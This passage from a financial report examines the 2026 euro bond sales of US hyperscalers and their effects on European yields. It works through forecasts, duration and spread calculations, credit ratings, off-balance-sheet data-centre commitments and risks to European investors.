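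The amounts and dates still make the euro bonds an unlikely cause. No hyperscaler sold any between Alphabet's May sale and 2 November, which covers nearly the whole period in which French yields rose. The €38.5bn they sold in 2026 equalled only 3% of the bonds and bills that EU and UK governments sold in the first quarter alone. That amount is larger relative to the bonds that investors keep for decades, but still far too small to explain a rise of 1.3 points.

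Economists often try to isolate a cause by comparing prices just before and after a piece of news. That is hard here because several pieces of news tend to arrive together. Jones and Cole (2026) report in *Shares slip as European bond bashing rumbles on* that investors sold French bonds again on 8 October. Oil and gas prices had jumped, and there were reports that large technology companies wanted to raise billions of dollars. Both push yields up, so the day's fall in French bond prices can't show how much each contributed. Looking only at the hours around a bond sale would remove some of the other news, but by then investors have usually been expecting the sale for weeks.

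Lane linked the higher long-term premium to larger and more frequent supply shocks, such as the loss of oil and gas, and to the greater amount of long-term interest-rate risk that investors have to absorb. Technology companies could add to the premium through the second cause, since every 30-year bond increases that risk, whether France or Meta sells it. But governments sell far more of these bonds, and the ECB is buying none. The ECB's November *Financial Stability Review* attributes the rise in long-term yields to higher inflation combined with growing concern about public finances.

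The French state's interest bill is due to rise from €79bn to €91bn in 2027 and to more than €100bn in 2028. If the hyperscalers' euro bonds had raised French yields by 5 basis points, which nobody has shown, the 2027 borrowing programme would cost about €170m a year more, a small amount next to that year's €12bn rise in the interest bill. Lagarde advised governments to protect themselves with sound public finances, which would help whatever was driving yields up. The ECB expects long-term yields to rise further in the coming years, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026).

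### How much could they borrow in 2027?

Most forecasts are for much more borrowing in 2027, so the ECB's August findings are a weak guide to the future. The forecasts differ in what they cover, and some are in dollars and others in euros.

| Forecaster | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | $420bn | Hyperscalers' bonds, gross |
| BNP Paribas | about $400bn | Hyperscalers' bonds, gross |
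| ING | about €60bn | Hyperscalers' bonds in euros, gross |
| BNP Paribas | €192bn | All investment-grade corporate bonds in euros, net |
| BNP Paribas | €80bn–€90bn | US companies' part of the €192bn |
| Fidelity International | €40bn–€60bn | Technology bonds in Europe, with no year given |

The Goldman Sachs and ING figures are from 第一财经. The $400bn figure is from The Next Web's *BNP says AI borrowing will end the credit bull market*, and the others are from Hedgeweek. John Lloyd of Janus Henderson gives an even larger figure, nearly $1tn, but it covers all debt for building AI worldwide, including debt from borrowers other than the hyperscalers.

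The forecasts agree fairly well, although they use different definitions. Goldman's forecast implies growth of about 45% from the roughly $290bn of bonds that the five hyperscalers sold in all currencies between January and early November 2026. ING's €60bn would be 56% more than the €38.5bn they sold in euros in 2026. At $1.12 to the euro, €60bn is about $67bn, or 16% of Goldman's total, close to the euro's 15% share in 2026. BNP Paribas expects US companies in all industries to sell €80bn to €90bn after repayments, which is large enough to include €60bn from the hyperscalers.

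BNP Paribas's €192bn needs more care. It looks only slightly higher than the €180bn of net corporate issuance that ING forecast for 2026, which might suggest that little will change. But BNP Paribas expects an increase of 83%, so its own figure for 2026 must be about €105bn:

192/1.83 ≈ 105

The two banks evidently count different bonds. By BNP Paribas's count, investors would have to put another €87bn a year into euro corporate bonds. US companies would account for 42% to 47% of the net supply.

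Viktor Hjort, BNP Paribas's global head of credit strategy, expects the borrowing to end the long rally in corporate bonds as the market moves "from bond scarcity to bond abundance". He thinks the hyperscalers already borrow enough in euros to compete with both companies and governments for investors' money. The ECB's evidence up to August doesn't support that, but October's wider spreads are consistent with it.

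If the hyperscalers added another €60bn of euro bonds by the end of 2027, their outstanding total would rise from around €55bn to €115bn. That is almost three times as much as when the ECB's economists studied the market. Their share of the euro corporate indices would rise to nearly 3%. Index funds would have to buy more of their bonds, and a larger part of other companies' spreads would depend on news about AI.

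Costs for other borrowers could rise faster than the supply of bonds. In the invented example above, increasing the extra supply from €15bn to €60bn would increase the rise in yields from 3.75 basis points to 15, but only if investors kept adding €3bn for each extra basis point. Funds that have reached their limit for Amazon or Alphabet can't buy more of those companies' bonds. It would help a little if more technology companies borrowed in Europe. Investors expect Microsoft to do so, according to Hedgeweek, and a fund with no room for Alphabet may still have some for Microsoft, unless it also limits its total exposure to technology.

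The forecasts could easily be wrong. For 2026, BNP Paribas's forecast of the hyperscalers' total bond sales was too low, and Morgan Stanley's forecast of their euro bond sales looks too high. The companies could also build fewer data centres, or move more of their borrowing into yen or sterling if euro spreads keep widening.

If ING's €60bn forecast is right, European companies will find it harder to avoid selling bonds at the same time as US tech companies. That total is equivalent to a €9bn sale about every eight weeks for a year. Companies can still plan around those sales in calm markets, but when bad news closes the market for several weeks, as can happen in a war, borrowers who have been waiting tend to sell as soon as it reopens.

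## What could European bondholders lose?

European investors are more likely to lose money on the hyperscalers' bonds from falling prices than from a default. By November 2026, the 2045 notes that Alphabet sold in May had lost about 10% of their value, even though S&P still rated the company AA+.

### Default, falling prices and forced sales

When a company defaults, it stops paying, and its bondholders usually recover part of their money after a restructuring or bankruptcy. Analysts often assume bondholders get 40% back, so an investor with €100m of bonds would lose €60m.

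If the spread on a bond widens, its price falls, but the company's payments don't change. An investor who has to sell before maturity takes the loss, while one who holds the bond until then still receives every coupon and the full principal.

A downgrade can turn a loss on paper into a real one. If rating agencies cut a company's rating to junk, funds that aren't allowed to own junk bonds have to sell, many of them at about the same time. The price can then fall further than the company's finances justify.

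Prices can fall a long way before default becomes likely, because they depend on how likely investors think it is. The part of the spread that pays for default risk is roughly

yearly chance of default × share of the money lost

Suppose investors put the chance of default at 0.2% a year and expect to lose 60% if it happens. They need a spread of 12 basis points to cover that risk. If bad results lead them to raise their estimate to 1%, they need 60 basis points. The extra 48 basis points would cut the price of a 19-year bond by about 5.5%, even though investors still see a 99% chance that the company won't default that year.

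Actual spreads also compensate investors for much more than default risk. Alphabet's 2045 notes, issued in November, have a spread of 185 basis points over mid-swaps. If default risk explained all of it, the chance of default would be 3.1% each year and about 45% over 19 years. Few investors can think default is that likely. Most of the spread probably compensates them for the risk that the price falls, the difficulty of selling, and buying more debt from a company that many funds already own.

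### How far do prices fall?

Duration measures how sensitive a bond's price is to its yield. It is the approximate percentage fall in price for each percentage-point rise in yield. For a bond that pays interest once a year and trades at face value,

duration = (1 − 1/(1 + y)ⁿ)/y

where y is the yield and n is the number of years to maturity. Alphabet's 19-year notes yielded 5.29% in November:

(1 − 1/1.0529¹⁹)/0.0529 ≈ 11.8

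If the bonds' yield rises by 50 basis points, their duration of 11.8 implies a price fall of about 11.8 × 0.5 = 5.9%. Recalculating the price in full gives a fall of 5.7%, because duration shrinks a little as yields rise.

The table compares Alphabet's notes with Meta's shortest and longest. Meta's durations are calculated from the coupons and prices that Rijo lists, and the losses come from full recalculations.

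| Bond | Years to maturity | Duration | Loss if yield rises 0.5 points | Loss if yield rises 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2031 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 1.9% | 7.3% |
| Alphabet, 2045 | 19 | 11.8 | 5.7% | 20.2% |
| Meta, 2065 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 6.7% | 22.6% |

Meta's longest notes, due in 2065, run twice as long as Alphabet's shorter notes. They are only slightly more sensitive to a rise in yields, because their 6.4% coupon returns money to investors sooner and, at such a high yield, a payment due in the 2060s is worth very little today. Alphabet's 2063 notes have a coupon of only 4.8%, and their duration was about 17 when the company sold them in May. They would lose more than Meta's 2065 notes for the same rise in yield.

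Interest makes up for some of the loss. Over one year, the yield on Alphabet's 19-year notes could rise by about 0.48 percentage points before the fall in price cancelled out the interest. There is less room for the yield to rise relative to German government bonds. Alphabet's notes paid 1.7 percentage points a year more than those bonds, so a 0.5-point increase in that spread would cancel out more than three years of the extra income.

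The effect on an insurer depends on why the yield rises. If interest rates rise generally, the bonds lose value, but the pensions it has promised also become cheaper to provide. If only the hyperscalers' spreads widen, the bonds lose value while the pensions cost about as much as before. An insurer that is well protected against changes in interest rates can therefore still be exposed to bad news about AI.

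Forecasts of wider spreads have tended to imply small losses for bondholders. In September BNP Paribas expected spreads on investment-grade euro bonds to widen by 6 basis points by the end of 2026, according to The Next Web. That would lower the price of a bond like Alphabet's by 0.7%. Spreads in Europe then widened by 11 basis points in October alone.

### How do the companies compare?

The table shows the S&P ratings of the five hyperscalers and how many steps each would have to fall to become junk. Spreads are for five-year dollar bonds over US Treasuries, and date from July for Amazon and from late October or early November for the others. The last column counts euro bonds sold since 2025.

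| Company | S&P rating | Steps to junk | Five-year spread, basis points | Euro bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AAA | 10 | 45 | older bonds only |
| Alphabet | AA+ | 9 | n/a | €28.25bn |
| Amazon | AA | 8 | 55 | €14.5bn |
| Meta | AA-, negative outlook | 7 | 110 | €9bn |
| Oracle | BBB- | 1 | about 270 | none known |

A negative outlook means S&P sees a substantial chance of a downgrade, usually within two years. S&P changed Meta's outlook to negative because higher AI investment could weaken the company's cash flow, 정 reports. A one-step downgrade would put Meta at A+, still far above junk, so ordinary investment-grade funds could keep the bonds. But some insurers and cautious funds want bonds rated AA- or better, and Meta would no longer qualify on S&P's scale.

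Oracle is the only one of the five close to junk. The Next Web reported that S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB- on 9 July 2026 because of its AI spending. Oracle's debt was then about 2.5 times its annual sales. One more cut by S&P might not push Oracle out of the investment-grade indices, because index providers usually combine the ratings of several agencies.

European funds that buy only euro bonds would not have to sell anything if Oracle were downgraded to junk. They could still lose money if the downgrade made investors more nervous about the other companies. European investors who own Oracle's dollar bonds would be affected directly.

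The price of credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, is another measure of the companies' credit risk. If protection on €100m of debt costs 100 basis points, the buyer pays €1m a year. The fee for five years of cover is usually close to the spread on a five-year bond, since both are compensation for taking the same default risk.

On the same assumption that bondholders lose 60% of their money in a default, the five-year bond spreads imply a chance of default of about 0.75% a year for Microsoft, 1.8% for Meta and 4.5% for Oracle, or roughly 4%, 9% and 21% over five years. These figures are too high as estimates of default, for the same reason as Alphabet's 45%, but they are useful for comparing the companies. Investors evidently see a much bigger difference between Microsoft and Meta than their three-step rating gap might suggest.

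### CoreWeave's junk bond

CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, mostly from Nvidia's AI chips, is a much riskier borrower than any company in the table. In June 2026 it sold €2bn of high-yield euro bonds, equal to less than 4% of the roughly €55bn of hyperscaler euro bonds outstanding. Investment-grade index funds don't have to buy CoreWeave's bonds.

Alphabet and Meta could pay their bondholders out of advertising revenue even if their AI projects lost money. CoreWeave has no large business outside AI. Its customers include Microsoft and Meta, so it also depends on the companies whose AI spending worries investors.

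For a bond like this, default matters more than duration. If the chance of default is 5% a year and investors would lose 60% of their money in a default, they need an extra 3 percentage points of yield to break even on average. The chance of a default within five years would be about 23%.

The 60% could also be too optimistic. CoreWeave would be most likely to fail when demand for AI computing was weak and other companies were also selling their chips, so its equipment might sell for little.

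### Debts that don't appear as debts

In November 2026 the ECB compared the rapid growth of AI borrowing with the dotcom bubble of the late 1990s and the US mortgage bubble before the 2008 financial crisis. Six of its economists explained the comparison in *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability*, a box in its *Financial Stability Review* (Puga, 2026).

The economists are mostly concerned about obligations that companies have signed but not yet recorded as debt. They put these at more than $4tn in the second quarter of 2026, well above the companies' recorded liabilities (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). The estimate covers eight companies: the five hyperscalers, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, and the AI developer Anthropic. It can't be compared directly with Nikkei's $1.65tn,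 which covers only the hyperscalers. The US Federal Reserve, using a different method, counted more than $3tn at seven companies.

A typical arrangement works like this:

1. Another company agrees to build a data centre, and a hyperscaler signs a contract to rent it for many years.
2. The owner borrows from banks, bond investors or private credit funds, using the promised rent to show that it can repay.
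3. The hyperscaler does not record the lease as a liability until the data centre opens, because US accounting rules don't require it to.

Meta's $27bn Hyperion data centre in Louisiana used a related structure. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital owns 80% of the joint venture behind it, so the full debt stayed off Meta's balance sheet. The bonds that financed it were rated A+ and yielded 6.58%.

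These contracts matter to holders of Meta's euro notes because Meta must pay both rent and bondholders from the same cash. In the ECB's adverse scenario, earnings disappoint while the hidden debts gradually appear on the companies' balance sheets. The combination of falling profits and higher measured debt puts their credit ratings under pressure. The bonds' prices would probably drop well before that process ended.

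The $4tn probably overstates what the group owes to outsiders. AI companies rent computing from cloud providers, and cloud providers buy chips from chipmakers, so part of what one of the eight has promised to pay may be income for another. This dependence is also a risk, because if one large customer can't pay, its suppliers lose revenue they were counting on to meet their own commitments.

The ECB's economists also worry that chipmakers often finance the customers who buy their chips, which makes demand look stronger. Reported profits can also be misleading, because some of Alphabet's and Amazon's recent income came from increases in the estimated value of their stakes in Anthropic. These gains don't bring in cash to pay bondholders, so operating cash flow is a better guide to the companies' strength.

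### Can they afford it?

The companies can easily cover the interest on their debt. Meta owes €479m (about $536m) a year in interest on its euro notes, which is roughly a day and a half of its operating cash flow at the third-quarter rate. If the roughly $700bn of debt that all five hyperscalers had in mid-2026 cost an average of 6%, they would pay $42bn a year, or about 6% of the roughly $710bn of operating cash flow expected for 2026.

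The Next Web reported in July that Gil Luria of the investment bank DA Davidson had told Bloomberg the companies' debt looked manageable and would look bad only if they were borrowing ten times as much. He is right if we consider only the interest figures.

The companies' $4tn of unrecorded commitments would add about $270bn a year to their payments if spread evenly over 15 years. Even on the pessimistic assumption that the five hyperscalers owed all of it, they could still pay, with interest and commitments together taking about 44% of their operating cash flow. If that cash flow halved, the payments would take nearly all of it and leave little for repaying old bonds or building anything new.

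In a downturn, a company's best protection is usually to stop building. The hyperscalers' capital spending was due to exceed their operating cash flow in 2026, so cutting it sharply would free up a lot of money for bondholders. Long-term contracts weaken this protection, because a company can postpone a planned data centre but can't easily cancel rent it has promised to pay.

Intel, the US chipmaker, shows how quickly a strong technology company can decline. The Next Web points out that Intel borrowed heavily for years, missed the boom in AI chips, and needed help from the US government and an investment from Nvidia. But Intel didn't default, and its shareholders suffered most, as is normal when a large company runs into trouble but survives.

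High ratings are only partly reassuring, because they are opinions about whether a company will repay, not about what its bonds will be worth next year. Duquerroy and colleagues also warned that the agencies' assumptions about AI companies' revenue and debt might be wrong. By November, spreads on hyperscalers' bonds had widened compared with those of companies with the same ratings, especially at long maturities. According to Colliander (2026), in *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, the ECB thought this might mean investors found the ratings too generous. Investors already holding too many of these bonds could equally explain some of the gap.

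### Long bonds and short-lived chips

The ECB also pointed out that the companies' debts last longer than much of what they pay for, particularly advanced chips. Computing equipment makes up about two thirds of a data centre's cost. If Meta spends the €1.5bn from its 2065 notes on a data centre, and the equipment is useful for six years, Meta would have to replace about €1bn of equipment by about 2033. It would still owe the €1.5bn for another 32 years, plus €96m of interest each year.

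Most of the debt comes due after the equipment wears out. Of Meta's €9bn, €5bn matures in 2038 or later. Meta will have to replace its chips more than once before those bonds mature, paying for new ones with earnings from the old ones or with money from elsewhere.

The mismatch is less alarming for Meta than the dates alone suggest, because its notes are a claim on the whole company. Meta can repay them from advertising revenue even if the data centre is empty. The mismatch is much more serious for a company such as CoreWeave, which earns most of its revenue from its chips.

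Long-term debt also makes a sudden crisis less likely. Before 2008, banks set up investment vehicles that bought long-term assets with money they had to borrow again every few months. When lenders stopped renewing the loans, the vehicles were in trouble almost immediately. In December 2007, Citigroup moved $49bn of assets from its vehicles onto its own balance sheet to avoid ratings downgrades and forced sales. Meta has until 2065 to repay its longest notes, so investors can't demand that money back next year. The mortgage bubble is a better comparison for the hidden commitments than for the hyperscalers' bonds.

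But the long maturities that protect Meta leave its investors with more price risk. Meta has locked in its interest rate for 38 years, and investors who need to sell before the bonds mature have to accept the market price.

### What if AI shares fall too?

European investors have much more to lose on US technology shares than on the hyperscalers' euro bonds. According to Colliander, the ECB estimates that US technology and AI companies make up 16% to 26% of the shares owned by the euro area's non-bank financial firms. Hyperscalers account for almost 8% of investment-grade euro bonds with more than ten years to maturity, and only about 1.5% of the broad indices.

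Suppose a pension fund has €500m in shares, a fifth of it in US technology, and €500m in a broad index of euro corporate bonds. If the technology shares fall by 30% and yields on the hyperscalers' bonds rise by one percentage point, the fund loses €30m on the shares and about €0.8m on the bonds, assuming those bonds have the same duration as Alphabet's 2045 notes. If the fund held only euro corporate bonds of more than ten years, it would lose about €4.4m on the hyperscalers' bonds.

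This fits Lagarde's view that a shock would reach the euro area mainly through falling share prices and contagion between markets, because European investors still had little exposure to AI debt. The possible triggers she named included competition from a cheaper open-source model and shortages of chips, energy or grid capacity.

Share prices already reflect expectations of extraordinary success. According to Lagarde's letter, analysts expect earnings per share in the technology part of the S&P 500 to grow by around 45% a year for three to five years, a rate that would triple them in three years. Bondholders only need the companies to have enough cash to pay interest and principal. AI companies could therefore fall far short of shareholders' expectations and still repay every bond.

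Hyperscalers' bonds may fall in price at the same time as shares. Carlo De Luca of Gamma Capital Markets told Morningstar that doubts about the return on data centres could both lower share prices and widen credit spreads. Government bonds, by contrast, usually provide some protection when shares fall, because investors seeking safety buy them and push yields down.

Suppose AI shares crash and German yields fall by half a point, while Alphabet's spread over German bonds widens by a full point. A 19-year German bond would gain about 7%, and Alphabet's 19-year notes would lose nearly 6%. An insurer that had chosen Alphabet for the extra 1.7 points a year would be about 13% worse off than if it had bought the German bond, equal to more than seven years of that extra income.

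Losses can spread further when investors have borrowed to buy. In July 2026 the US hedge fund Situational Awareness came close to collapse after leveraged bets on AI went wrong, and its assets fell from around $45bn to $10bn, according to Colliander. A fund in that position has to sell what it can, and the hyperscalers' bonds are among the easier corporate bonds to sell because there are so many of them. Those sales can push prices down, so other bondholders can lose money even if they have borrowed nothing.

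Banks look better protected than funds. They have little direct exposure to AI assets, although the ECB warned that losses could reach them through their close links with funds and other financial firms. An earlier ECB stress test found a similar pattern in private credit, which is lending by funds instead of banks. Insurance Journal's *Private Credit Losses May Hit Insurers More Than Banks, ECB Says* (2026) reports that banks lost at most 1.3% of their equity in the test, and that pension funds lost the most relative to total assets. The test did not cover the hyperscalers' euro bonds, but pension funds are among the main buyers of those too.
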